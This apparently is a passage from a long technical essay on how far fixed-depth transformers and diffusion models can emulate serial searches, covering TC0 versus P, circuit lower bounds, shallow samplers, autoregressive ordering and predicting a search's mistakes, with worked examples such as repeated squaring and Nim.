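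In each round of the greedy pass, the network has to find the vertices to accept and then make the deletions. Each task takes about two layers of gates, one for pairs of vertices and one for single vertices. As a rough estimate based on London and Kanade's construction, a round then takes about eight transformer layers, so a hundred-layer network has room for twelve rounds.

Every round before the last removes at least two vertices, so twelve rounds are enough for any graph of up to 24 vertices in any order, including graphs built from circuits. For larger graphs, the number of rounds can depend heavily on the order. A row of a thousand vertices ordered from end to end needs 500 rounds, which would take about 4,000 layers. If the order is random, there is a more than 99% chance that the same row needs at most four rounds, or 32 layers. By Fischer and Noever's result on dependency paths, a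 fifth round would require nine adjacent vertices whose places in the order increase from one end to the other. Any given nine do so in a given direction with probability 1 in 362,880, and there are fewer than 2,000 ways to choose nine adjacent vertices and a direction.

This estimate requires a blank token for every pair of vertices, or about a million for the thousand-vertex row. It also assumes suitable weights, which training might never find. Still, it shows that a hundred layers can be enough for a P-complete search on small inputs, and on much larger inputs that were not designed to be hard.

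### What is proved without a conjecture

For the hardest searches, the limit can probably be proved without a conjecture. A computer can evaluate the circuits for a fixed transformer using only logarithmic memory, and by the space hierarchy theorem, polynomial memory solves strictly more problems than logarithmic memory. A fixed-depth transformer with one set of weights therefore cannot predict, for every linear program, the solution that the simplex method reaches with Dantzig's rule. This argument depends on the translations in the PSPACE-completeness proofs running in logarithmic memory, as such translations normally do.

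Another example is counting the perfect matchings in a bipartite graph. This number is the permanent of the square table of zeros and ones that represents the graph. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that no transformer of the kind they study can compute the permanent of every such table. One forward pass of such a transformer therefore can't exactly emulate a search that lists all the perfect matchings and reports how many it found.

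Neither result covers the searches in P. The closest unconditional theorem is about chains of lookups. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) consider a text that lists *L* functions as tables, in the reverse of the order in which they apply, followed by a query. The first function gives a value, the second takes that value and part of the query as its inputs, and so on through the last function.

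Language models are mostly decoders, in which each position can attend only to earlier positions. When a decoder processes one of the tables, it doesn't yet know which entry will matter, and the table is too long to summarise in a few numbers. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with *L* layers cannot solve the task if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(1/2^(4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer, *d* the width of each head, *p* the number of bits of precision and *n* the length of the text. One more layer makes the task easy, even for a very narrow network.

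The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. If *H* × *d* is 4,096 and *p* is 16, their product is 65,536, and the theorem applies to a two-layer network only when the text has at least 2^4096 tokens. The theorem therefore has no practical consequences for current models.

The theorem's connection to serial depth is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues note that an encoder, in which positions can attend both forwards and backwards, solves the same task with a number of layers proportional only to log *L*. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, with their idealised attention, a decoder can imitate an encoder if the text is padded, for each layer, with as many blank tokens as it has tokens. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from the decoder being unable to attend forwards.

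Another unconditional result covers every method that finds a good answer, whichever search it imitates. *Circuit Lower Bounds for the p-Spin Optimization Problem* (Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein, 2021) studies a problem from physics with *n* variables, each set to +1 or −1. Every group of *p* variables has a random coupling of +1 or −1, and the score is the sum over all groups of the group's coupling times the product of its variables. For even *p* of at least 4, they proved that any polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that always gets within a certain constant factor of the best score has depth at least log *n* / (2 log log *n*).

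The proof uses a gap in the set of good solutions. Two near-optimal solutions, whether to the same problem or to two related ones, are almost always either very similar or very different. Suppose a random problem turns into an unrelated one as its couplings change one at a time. The circuit's solution at the end must be very different from its solution at the start. But a shallow circuit of these gates has a small chance of never changing its output much at any step, and that chance is larger than the chance that the gap is missing. So in some runs the gap is present and the output changes only in small steps. The output would then have to pass through the gap, which is impossible if the circuit always gives good solutions.

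*Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits*, an earlier paper (2020), gives a similar depth bound for finding large independent sets, so the result extends to problems like the one in the five-vertex example. Neither bound rules out much in practice. With a million variables, the formula for the p-spin problem gives a bound of fewer than three layers of gates.

More importantly, the proof doesn't cover majority gates, which transformers can simulate. A single majority gate is far more sensitive to changes in its inputs than a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be. Adding majority gates reduces the depth needed to tell whether a string of length *n* has an odd number of ones from nearly log *n* / log log *n* to a constant.

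### Why nobody has separated TC0 from P

The conditional theorem about the greedy pass needs TC0 to be smaller than P. Between them lie NC and a smaller class, NC1, which contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth solve when each gate takes at most two inputs. Recognising any regular language is in NC1. Each of these classes contains the one before:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ NC ⊆ P.

Most complexity theorists believe that every step in this chain is strict, but nobody has proved that any step is. The theorem needs only one strict step, so its assumption is safer than either the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 or the conjecture that NC differs from P.

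The best known limits on circuits with majority gates are very weak. According to Chen and colleagues, they show only that some problems need at least *n*^(1 + *c*^(−*d*)) wires at depth *d*, where *c* is a constant greater than 1. As the depth grows, this bound approaches *n* wires, while TC0 allows *n*² or *n*¹⁰⁰. Even raising the bound to *n*^(1 + 1/*d*) would be a breakthrough. Chen and colleagues prove their theorem for decoders because a comparable theorem for encoders would imply new limits on these circuits.

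In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich found one reason for the lack of progress, which complexity theorists call the natural proofs barrier. Many proofs that a function has no small circuits rely on a property that the function has but no function with small circuits has. A proof is "natural" if a large share of all functions have the property and a computer can check for it efficiently from a full table of the function's values. Such a check could also distinguish a table produced by a small circuit from a table of random bits.

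Cryptographers, however, have built pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but which no efficient test should be able to tell from random functions without it. Naor and Reingold constructed some that TC0 circuits can compute and that are pseudorandom if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard enough. If they are, no natural proof can show that a problem lies outside non-uniform TC0. A proof would have to use a different kind of argument, such as one based on a property that few functions have.

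### What changed in the autumn of 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. They showed that algebraic circuits, which build polynomials by addition and multiplication, cannot compute the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix in polynomial size, although they can compute the determinant. Anthropic proved the best bound, that the circuit size must be at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* > 0. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs end with a diagonalisation, an argument that rules out every candidate circuit in turn, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

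The theorem doesn't settle the corresponding question for Boolean circuits. In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. For example, a randomised algorithm can quickly tell whether an algebraic circuit of the relevant kind computes anything other than zero, while the comparable problem for Boolean circuits is NP-complete even at depth two. The corresponding Boolean statement would also be about the permanent, which is probably much harder than anything in P, so proving it would leave open whether a TC0 circuit can follow a greedy pass. The same blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) discusses a lower bound for matrix multiplication from the same month, but that result is also about arithmetic circuits.

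As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proved that TC0 differs from NC1, or that NC differs from P. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists the company's results in theoretical computer science and related fields as of October 7, contains neither proof. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether P is larger than TC0.

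Another result from that autumn gives reason for caution about all such conjectures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant greater than 0. Researchers had used the hypothesis since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

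The claimed refutation of ETH changes nothing for practical searches. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the method that practical SAT solvers use. The refutation also concerns total work and gives no new way to run a P-complete search in parallel.

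But like the earlier evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the evidence for TC0 ≠ P consists largely of decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. A similarly small adjustment seems reasonable for TC0 ≠ P. The Exponential Time Hypothesis specified a rate of growth, and the new algorithm improves on that rate only slightly. If TC0 equalled P, every polynomial-time computation could be done in constant depth, which would be far more surprising.

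### Repeated squaring and stored knowledge

A network can sometimes avoid serial steps because its weights contain a useful fact. Suppose that the task is to start with 3 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time. The results are 9, 11, 16, 11, 16, 11, 16, 11, 16 and 11. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one. (The quick repetition comes from the small numbers. With a modulus of several hundred digits, nobody could expect to see the sequence repeat.)

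Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can take a shortcut. Squaring 3 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By Euler's theorem, the powers of 3 modulo 35 repeat every (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24 places, so 1,024 can be replaced by its remainder after division by 24, which is 16. 3¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 35, so 3 to the power 1,024 does too.

The saving grows with the number of squarings. For a trillion squarings with a 2,048-bit modulus, reducing the exponent takes about 40 squarings and computing the final power takes about 2,000 more. Cryptographers believe that nobody can avoid the trillion squarings without knowing the factors, and they use this to make puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve.

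If the modulus and the starting number never change, the weights can store even more. One table holds 2¹, 2², 2⁴ and 2⁸ modulo 24, which are 2, 4, 16 and 16. For ten squarings, the network needs 2¹⁰ modulo 24. Ten is 8 + 2, so it multiplies the entries for 2⁸ and 2² to get 64, which is 16 modulo 24. A second table holds 3¹, 3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and 3¹⁶ modulo 35, and the entry for 3¹⁶ is the answer, 11. For other numbers of squarings, the network selects different entries and multiplies them. TC0 circuits can multiply many numbers together and find remainders, so the calculation has constant depth for any number of squarings, as long as the tables are long enough.

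Someone still had to do the serial work of finding the factors and filling in the tables, but that work is done once, before any question is asked, and its results can be used for every later question. A network trained on the outputs of one search could benefit in the same way if its problems have something in common, such as the same map for a route planner or the same openings for a chess engine. The knowledge can also be in the input. Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that evaluates any TC0 circuit written in its prompt, so a prompt can supply a shortcut that the weights lack.

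Stored facts help much less when each question depends on new ones. If every question has its own large modulus, the weights cannot hold all the factors, and the network has to factor the modulus or do the squarings. The hard cases for the greedy pass are similar. Each graph can encode a different circuit with different inputs, so knowing the result for one graph may not help with the next.

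## Can a network sample outcomes that it could not compute?

The limits on a single forward pass apply to computing, where the network receives a problem and must return the search's answer. A sampler instead turns random bits into outputs with the right probabilities. For some distributions, this can take far less depth than computing the answer to a given problem.

### Sampling a string with its parity

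The standard example is the parity of a string (whether it has an odd number of ones), which AC0 circuits cannot compute. Yet a much weaker kind of circuit can produce a uniformly random string together with its parity, as Filmus, Leigh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sampling and Certifying Symmetric Functions*. The circuit takes *n* random bits, r₁ to rₙ, and outputs the string

r₁, r₁⊕r₂, r₂⊕r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⊕rₙ

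followed by rₙ as its parity. The symbol ⊕ means 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Each output depends on at most two random bits, however long the string is. For three bits, the circuit produces these outputs:

| Random bits | String | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 011 | 0 |
| 011 | 010 | 1 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 |
| 101 | 111 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 | 0 |
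| 111 | 100 | 1 |

Each of the eight strings appears once, so the string is uniformly random, and its parity is right every time. (From top to bottom, the strings follow the same Gray code as the corners of Klee and Minty's cube.)

Each rᵢ is the parity of the first *i* bits of the string. A program that computes parity by reading the string works out these running parities one after another. The sampler instead picks them all at random and then fills in the matching string, with a 1 wherever the running parity changes.

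This method also works for chains that are harder to compute. Suppose a text lists *n* shuffles of five cards and then the final arrangement. Liu and colleagues include computing the final arrangement from the shuffles among their examples of problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve, assuming it lies outside TC0. A sampler can instead pick the *n* successive arrangements at random and, for each neighbouring pair, output the one shuffle that turns the first into the second. The method requires a fresh random input at every step and, for any pair of successive states, an input that takes the first to the second.

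AC0 circuits can also sample a random string together with its majority bit, even though they cannot compute that bit from the string. They first pick the number of ones with the right probabilities, which determines the majority bit. They then write that many ones followed by zeros and shuffle the string. They can do the shuffle because AC0 circuits can sample an almost perfectly random permutation, a result cited in *Locally Sampleable Uniform Symmetric Distributions* (Kane, Ostuni and Wu, 2024).

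### Choosing the answer before the problem

Cryptography has more extreme examples, such as one-way permutations, which rearrange a set of values and are easy to compute but hard to undo. A likely candidate raises a fixed number to the power *y* and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed prime. With the number 2 and the prime 11, the exponents 1 to 10 give 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each value from 1 to 10 appears once.

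To produce a random problem with its answer, a sampler picks an exponent, say 9, and computes the remainder, 6. Someone who sees only the 6 has to find the exponent. If the prime has thousands of digits, no published method does this in a practical time on an ordinary computer. The sampler's calculation is shallow because a TC0 circuit can use stored powers, like those in the repeated-squaring example, to find the remainder in constant depth.

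A greedy pass is also easier to sample if the sampler draws the answer first. Suppose each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/2 and the pass goes through the vertices in numerical order. Once it has accepted *k* vertices, it accepts the next vertex with probability 1/2ᵏ, because all *k* possible edges to accepted vertices must be absent. The sampler can therefore use these probabilities to draw the greedy set without a graph. It then draws the edges so that accepted vertices have none between them, each rejected vertex has at least one to an earlier accepted vertex, and each remaining pair has an edge with probability 1/2.

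With three vertices, this gives {1, 2, 3} with probability 1/8, {1, 2} with probability 3/8, and {1, 3} and {1} with probability 1/4 each. These probabilities are correct because one of the eight possible graphs leads to the first set, three lead to the second and two lead to each of the others. The gaps between acceptances are independent, so a TC0 circuit can draw them all at once, to within a tiny error, and add them up to locate the accepted vertices. It can then draw all the edges at the same time, so the sampler doesn't have to run any rounds of the greedy pass.

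### Why a predictor rarely benefits

People who write puzzles often start from the solution. A Sudoku setter can fill in a grid and then remove digits, and a teacher can choose the roots of an equation before expanding it. A language model that sees the puzzle before the solution has to work out what the author already knew. Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can take more ability than writing it rests partly on this asymmetry.

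A left-to-right model that matches the joint distribution of problems and answers must still compute the probability of the answer given the problem. The joint probability is the probability of the problem times this conditional probability, and the model has to supply the latter once the problem has been written. An ordinary transformer also has no hidden source of randomness. Its forward pass is deterministic and outputs probabilities for the next token. Randomness enters only when a token is sampled, and that token is then visible. The model can therefore use the random bits r₁ to rₙ in its computation only if it writes them down.

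Failing to compute an outcome can barely raise the training loss. For example, if each text consists of 1,000 random bits followed by their parity, a perfect model has an average loss of 1,000 bits per text, and a model that guesses the parity has an average loss of 1,001. The second loss is only 0.1% higher, but the guessing model's distribution has a total variation distance of 1/2 from the true distribution.

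The order of the text can greatly affect how hard it is to generate. If the exponent comes before the remainder, each step is easy for the model, but if it comes after, the model has to undo the one-way permutation. Similarly, a greedy set followed by a graph is easy to generate, but an arbitrary graph followed only by a verdict on its last vertex requires the P-complete calculation. If the text instead lists the whole set in order after the graph, the model can read each earlier decision from the text, so the answer serves as a chain of thought. No order helps with parity, because the last symbol always depends on all the others.

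A model benefits when it can choose the problem as well as the solution. If it is asked to invent exercises with solutions, for example, it can write the solution first and then an exercise to match. A network that turns random noise into a whole output at once can also use the noise as hidden coin flips, as the parity sampler does.

A network that emulates a search can also be used to sample problems and answers together. Suppose the network's output distribution is at an average total variation distance of 0.1 from the search's over randomly drawn problems. Anyone who can draw the problems can then run the network on them to sample problem-answer pairs, whose distribution is also at distance 0.1 from the search's. So a proof that no shallow circuit can even roughly sample a search's problems and answers together would show that no shallow network can emulate the search even on average.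 P-completeness cannot establish this because it concerns the worst case.

### What shallow circuits provably cannot sample

In 2012, the complexity theorist Emanuele Viola proposed a systematic search for distributions that are hard to sample. The results so far are strongest for circuits in which each output depends on at most a constant number *d* of random bits, as in the parity sampler, where *d* = 2.

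Filmus and colleagues conjectured that such circuits can sample very few symmetric distributions, in which a string's probability depends only on how many ones it contains. Kane and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2024. If a symmetric distribution is also uniform over the strings that can occur, and such a circuit samples it with a small error, then for long strings it must be close to one of six distributions: always all zeros, always all ones, a fair coin toss between those two, or the uniform distribution over strings with an even number of ones, strings with an odd number of ones, or all strings.

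Kane, Ostuni and Wu (2025), in *Symmetric Distributions from Shallow Circuits*, extended the result to symmetric distributions that are not uniform. Any that a shallow circuit can produce must be close to a mixture of the even strings, the odd strings, and strings of independent bits that are each 1 with a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵈ. The probability is restricted in this way because each output bit depends on *d* random bits, which have 2ᵈ equally likely settings. If *d* is ten, the closest a circuit can come to a probability of 1/3 is 341/1024. The difference is hard to detect from one output bit, but counting the ones among tens of millions of output bits would reveal it.

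Polynomials are a stronger model. Each output is 1 if a sum of products of random bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each product has at most *d* factors, but the number of products is unlimited, so one output can depend on every random bit. For example, r₁r₂ ⊕ r₃r₄ equals 1 with probability 3/8, which is not a multiple of 1/4 even though *d* is 2. *On Sampling Lower Bounds for Polynomials* (Khodabandeh and Shinkar, 2026) proves that for any fixed *d*, the probability that such a polynomial equals 1 differs from 1/3 by at least some fixed amount. It also proves that for large *n*, the joint output of *n* such polynomials is at a total variation distance close to 1 from *n* independent bits that are each 1 with probability 1/3.

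Whether a distribution is hard to sample can depend heavily on the model of computation. In *Sampling Permutations with Cell Probes is Hard*, Alekseev, Göös and colleagues (2025) studied samplers that store random numbers from 1 to *n* in cells and look up *d* of them to compute each output. They proved that sampling a random permutation of *n* items requires *d* to be at least roughly the square root of log *n*. A known shuffling network uses about log² *n* lookups per output.

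The argument has two cases, which are simplest when the sampler fixes its lookups in advance. If the output has low entropy (little randomness), it often falls in a set of sequences so small that a random permutation would almost never be in it. If the entropy is high, many of its entries are nearly independent of each other, and two of them are probably equal, which never happens in a permutation. The argument does not apply to AC0 circuits, because a single gate can read all the random bits at once.

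Alekseev and colleagues mention two other distributions that researchers have found hard for AC0 circuits to sample. One is a random codeword from a good error-correcting code, which is a large set of strings that all differ from each other in many places. The other is a random input paired with the value of a particular yes-or-no function that Viola constructed. AC0 circuits can get within a total variation distance of 1/2 of this second distribution by drawing a random input and guessing the value, but they cannot get much closer.

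Many of these proofs use extractors. An extractor is a function that returns a nearly fair bit when applied to any source of a certain kind that contains enough randomness. Byramji, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Hard-to-Sample Distributions from Robust Extractors*, describe an argument of Viola's that such a source cannot sample a random string *x* together with the extractor's bit E(*x*):

1. Suppose that a simple sampler produces these pairs perfectly. Change it so that it keeps *x* when the bit is 1 and replaces *x* with a fresh random string when the bit is 0.
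2. The changed sampler is still simple and its output still contains plenty of randomness, so E should return 1 about half the time.
3. But E returns 1 on every string that the sampler kept, which happens in half of all runs, and on half of the replacements. That makes three-quarters in total, which is a contradiction.

This argument rules out only samplers with a very small error. A less accurate sampler might put much of its probability on a few strings, and an ordinary extractor guarantees nothing in that case. Byramji and colleagues therefore use extractors whose guarantee still holds when there are a few such strings. They obtain a distance of about 1/4 for one pair and close to 1 for many independent pairs. Their method covers almost every model for which researchers already had such results.

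These results fall well short of covering transformers. As of April 2026, according to Byramji and colleagues, nobody knew an explicit distribution that is hard to sample for AC0 circuits with added mod *p* gates, which test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by a prime *p*. TC0 circuits can perform the same test with majority gates, so nobody had an explicit example for TC0 either. A counting argument shows that hard distributions exist, but it doesn't identify one. Roman Smolensky answered the corresponding question for computing in 1987, when he proved that AC0 circuits with mod 3 gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity. The *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026 includes work on sampling tables of numbers and smooth distributions, but no title in its theoretical computer science list concerns this gap.

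### Writing from left to right

An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, computing the probabilities for each token from the tokens before it. This order can be an obstacle even for models far deeper than a transformer. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that if P ≠ NP, there is an autoregressive model and an easily checked filter such that no polynomial-time autoregressive model has exactly the distribution of the outputs that pass the filter. The paper adapts an idea from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* by Lin and colleagues.

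In an example based on 3-SAT, the first model writes a random list of conditions, each on three variables, and then assigns the variables random true or false values. The filter keeps the text only if the values satisfy every condition. A model that matched the filtered distribution would give a list of conditions positive probability exactly when some choice of values satisfies it. Since the model can compute that probability in polynomial time, it would solve 3-SAT.

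But the same distribution is easy to sample in the opposite order. Each condition rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so every choice of values satisfies exactly 7/8 of all possible conditions. A sampler can choose the values uniformly and then draw each condition independently from the ones those values satisfy. This gives exactly the filtered distribution, and a shallow circuit can draw all the conditions at once.

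The theorem applies only to exact matching. Its proof relies on the difference between a probability of zero and a very small one, and Kim and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A model could fail to match exactly and still have almost no excess loss. One-way permutations are a more robust obstacle. A polynomial-time model that received the remainder first and output the right exponent even 1% of the time would break the permutation.

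Running the first model until a text passes the filter gives the right distribution but can take many tries. Random values satisfy ten random conditions 26% of the time, and 100 conditions less than twice in a million tries. Kim and colleagues instead train a model to approximate the filtered distribution, then discard the texts that fail the filter. They proved that the trained model's excess log loss equals the excess that remains after discarding failures plus ln(1/pass rate). An excess of 0.69 (ln 2) therefore guarantees that at least half of the model's texts pass.

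A similar difficulty arises when someone uses a trained model in a different order. Conditioning on a beginning is easy, because the model continues from it. But *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* by Pachet and Roy (2026) shows that conditioning exactly on an ending, a fixed length or the passages on either side of a gap can involve counting problems at least as hard as 3-SAT.

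Their construction uses a model that writes random values for *m* variables and then checks whether they satisfy a given list of conditions. If they do, it stops. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol and then stops. The probability of the shorter text is the number of satisfying choices divided by 2ᵐ. For example, if five of the eight choices for three variables satisfy the conditions, the probability is 5/8. Anyone who can compute this probability exactly can therefore count the satisfying choices.

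To meet such a constraint exactly while writing from left to right, a model would need, before each token, the probability that each possible continuation will end as required. Pachet and Roy point out that practical systems for filling gaps avoid calculating these probabilities, often by training a separate model for the task. That model can work well, but its distribution is generally not the original model's distribution given the constraint.

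### Searches with hidden coins

Many searches make random choices that never appear in their output. An emulator of such a search only has to match the distribution of results. It can use different random choices, or none of the search's steps.

The billiard-ball computer of Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, which Liu and colleagues cite, shows how much computation an emulator can avoid. Balls that bounce off each other and off walls can carry out any computation, and in a grid version every step can be undone. Predicting the grid after a given number of steps from a given start is P-complete. But if the start is hidden and uniformly random, the grid is uniformly random after any number of steps, because each step only rearranges the set of possible grids. An emulator can therefore sample the outcome by returning a uniformly random grid, without simulating the steps.

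If the text shows both the start and the end, the parity trick doesn't help, because no new randomness enters between them. A sampler can pick the grid at the halfway point and run the steps forwards and backwards from there at the same time. This halves the serial depth, but the depth still grows with the number of steps.

The physicist Jonathan Machta and the computer scientist Raymond Greenlaw studied similar questions in the 1990s for growth models, which simulate how clusters form. In diffusion-limited aggregation, particles wander in one at a time and stick where they first touch the cluster, which produces branching shapes. Computing the final cluster when every particle's walk is given is P-complete.

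Eden growth looks just as serial, because the cluster gains one random neighboring cell at each step. Machta and Greenlaw found a fast parallel method that makes different random choices. In one version, every cell gets a random waiting time, and a cell joins the cluster at the smallest total waiting time along any path to it from the starting cell. Parallel computers can find such shortest paths in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of cells. With suitably distributed waiting times, the clusters have the same distribution as those of the original process.

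If NC is smaller than P, the P-completeness result for diffusion-limited aggregation rules out a fast parallel way to follow given walks. Some other procedure might still sample the same clusters quickly, but nobody seems to have found one.

When the search's coin tosses are hidden, a language model has an extra task, because it has to output probabilities. If a randomised search answers yes or no, the probability of "yes" is the share of all possible sequences of coin tosses that lead to it. If each run is shallow, a network can estimate this share by simulating many runs in parallel, using coin tosses stored in its weights. About 10,000 runs give the probability to within roughly one percentage point. Estimating the probability of an answer that the search gives once in a million runs would take millions of simulated runs.

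### Why more denoising steps may not add depth

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and some text, start from random noise and pass it repeatedly through a network called the backbone, which removes a little noise each time. The noise provides hidden coins. Because each step depends on the one before, a model that takes a thousand steps might seem to have a thousand times the serial depth of one forward pass.

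Liu and colleagues proved that, for many tasks, the extra steps add only a constant amount. If a diffusion model with a TC0 backbone solves a problem with high probability, even with unlimited steps, the problem is in TC0. Their proof begins with an existing bound on the total variation distance between the model's output and the true distribution after *T* steps:

distance ≤ *c* × (*D* (log *T*)³ / *T* + *ε* √(log *T*)),

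where *D* measures the dimension of the set of correct outputs, *ε* is the backbone's average error in estimating how to remove noise, and *c* is a constant. If *D* stays fixed as problems get longer and *ε* is small enough, some fixed number of steps already brings the distance below 1/2. The model then gives the correct answer more than half the time after a constant number of constant-depth passes.

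The rest of the proof removes the randomness. The circuit runs many copies of the model with different noise and takes a majority vote. For inputs of 1,000 bits and a model that is right 60% of the time, with about 35,000 copies, some fixed choice of noise gives the correct answer on every input. The proof shows only that this choice exists, so the result is about non-uniform TC0.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about *ε*. When a problem has a single correct answer, the ideal backbone must point towards that answer even when its input is pure noise. An accurate backbone therefore nearly solves the problem at the first step, and later steps add little. For a problem outside TC0, the theorem implies that no constant-depth backbone can be this accurate on all inputs.

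Practical results are consistent with a low effective depth. Liu and colleagues cite findings that image quality stops improving at about 300 steps, that a diffusion language model predicts text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024, and that further training can cut the number of steps some models need to between one and four.

The theorem has two exceptions. The first is a backbone with a large *ε*, which may result from poor training or from training for something other than removing noise. In principle, the repeated steps can then carry out any computation, using the partly denoised output as memory. The second is a set of correct outputs whose dimension grows with the size of the problem. The greedy pass has only one correct output when the order is specified. If the order is hidden, a row of *n* vertices has exponentially many possible sets, and the dimension grows in proportion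 to *n*. The theorem therefore does not limit a diffusion model that must reproduce the whole distribution of the shuffled search.

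## Are a search's mistakes harder to reproduce than its successes?

To emulate an unreliable search, a network has to produce each wrong answer with the same probability as the search does. Whether this is harder than finding the right answer depends on what causes the mistakes. Common causes are random noise in the final choice, a flawed way of scoring candidates, stopping too early, and getting stuck at a local optimum, which is a candidate that no small change improves.

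### What a predictor has to compute

The simplest case is noise in the final choice. Suppose a search finds the true value of every option but then picks one at random, with better options more likely. A common model is the softmax rule, which picks each option with probability proportional to e^(value/*T*), where the temperature *T* sets the amount of noise. A predictor that has the values needs only exponentials, a sum and a division to compute these probabilities, and a transformer's attention steps already do this arithmetic.

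Mistakes caused by a flawed scoring formula can also be easy to predict. If a chess player overvalues queens and looks only one move ahead, a predictor can learn the player's formula instead of the correct one, and the flawed formula may well be simpler. If the player looks several moves ahead, the predictor also has to work out how the flaw affects the final choice. One badly scored position deep in the tree may or may not change the move, depending on the other scores.

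When a search stops too early, the predictor needs the best candidate the search had found by then. Suppose a player considers four moves worth 2, 5, 3 and 9, in that order, and is equally likely to stop after any of them. The player then picks the move worth 2 with probability 1/4, the one worth 5 with probability 1/2 and the one worth 9 with probability 1/4. A predictor can compute the best value so far at every stopping point all at once, but this is harder if the value of each move determines which move the player considers next.

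*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles that reveal when people stop planning early. Players trace a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time works. In others, this leads to a dead end, and players have to plan up to eight gems ahead. To predict where a player who plans less far ahead will go wrong, a predictor has to work out where the shorter plan leads.

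To predict which local optimum a search will reach, a predictor needs to know which starting points lead to each one. Suppose eight points in a row have heights 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, 6, 8 and 7. A search starts at a random point and keeps moving to its highest neighbour until no neighbour is higher. It ends at height 4 from the first three points and at height 8 from the other five, so it misses the highest peak in 3/8 of its runs. On a line, a predictor can find the peak reached from every starting point at the same time. No general method for doing this quickly is known for local search on a graph, where predicting the stopping point can be PSPACE-complete.

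The right answer alone isn't enough to predict even a search's successes. A predictor given only the fact that the highest peak is 8 can't predict that the search finds it five times in eight.

Mistakes can also be much easier to reproduce than right answers. Suppose someone tries to factor a large number by testing the ten smallest primes and gives up if none of them divides it. A shallow circuit can do the ten divisions in parallel and predict the outcome every time, even when nobody can find the factors.

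### A Nim player who looks two plies ahead

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps have 3, 4 and 5 objects, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Their XOR has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of ones, so here it is 010. A player can force a win by always leaving an XOR of zero. Of the twelve possible moves here, only reducing the heap of 3 to 1 does this. TC0 circuits can find a winning move for any number of heaps, because they can compute the parity of every column at once.

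A player who doesn't know this rule could instead look two plies ahead, at each move and each reply, and score each resulting position as the largest heap minus the total of the others. This formula is reasonable because the player to move can always win if the largest heap is bigger than the others combined. The player assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, and picks the move for which that lowest score is highest.

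There are 113 sequences of a move and a reply. After the winning move, the worst reply reduces the heap of 5 to 4, leaving heaps of 1, 4 and 4, which score 4 − 5 = −1. Taking the whole heap of 3 scores 0, because the worst reply leaves two heaps of 4. Taking the whole heap of 4 or 5 also scores 0, and every other move scores less, so the player removes a whole heap. All three of these moves lose, because the opponent can make the two remaining heaps equal and then copy every move.

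Suppose the player breaks ties at random and counts any finished game as won or lost. Deeper searches with the same formula give these results:

| Plies searched | Moves with the best score | Probability of the winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Taking any whole heap (3 moves) | 0 |
| 4 | All 12 moves | 1/12 |
| 6 | Reducing 3 to 1 | 1 |

The XOR rule predicts only the six-ply player. Someone who studies the two-ply search can also find a rule for it ("take a whole heap"), but that rule fails at four plies. A different scoring formula would need another rule, and there may not be one.

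For a fixed number of plies, this search has constant depth, like the four-ply chess search. These heaps are small enough that a predictor could keep a table of all 120 possible positions and update it once per ply. If the number of plies grows with the problem, a predictor that follows the tree needs more layers, while one that uses the XOR rule still needs only a constant number. So the hardest players to predict are probably those who search deeply but stop before they reach the right answer.

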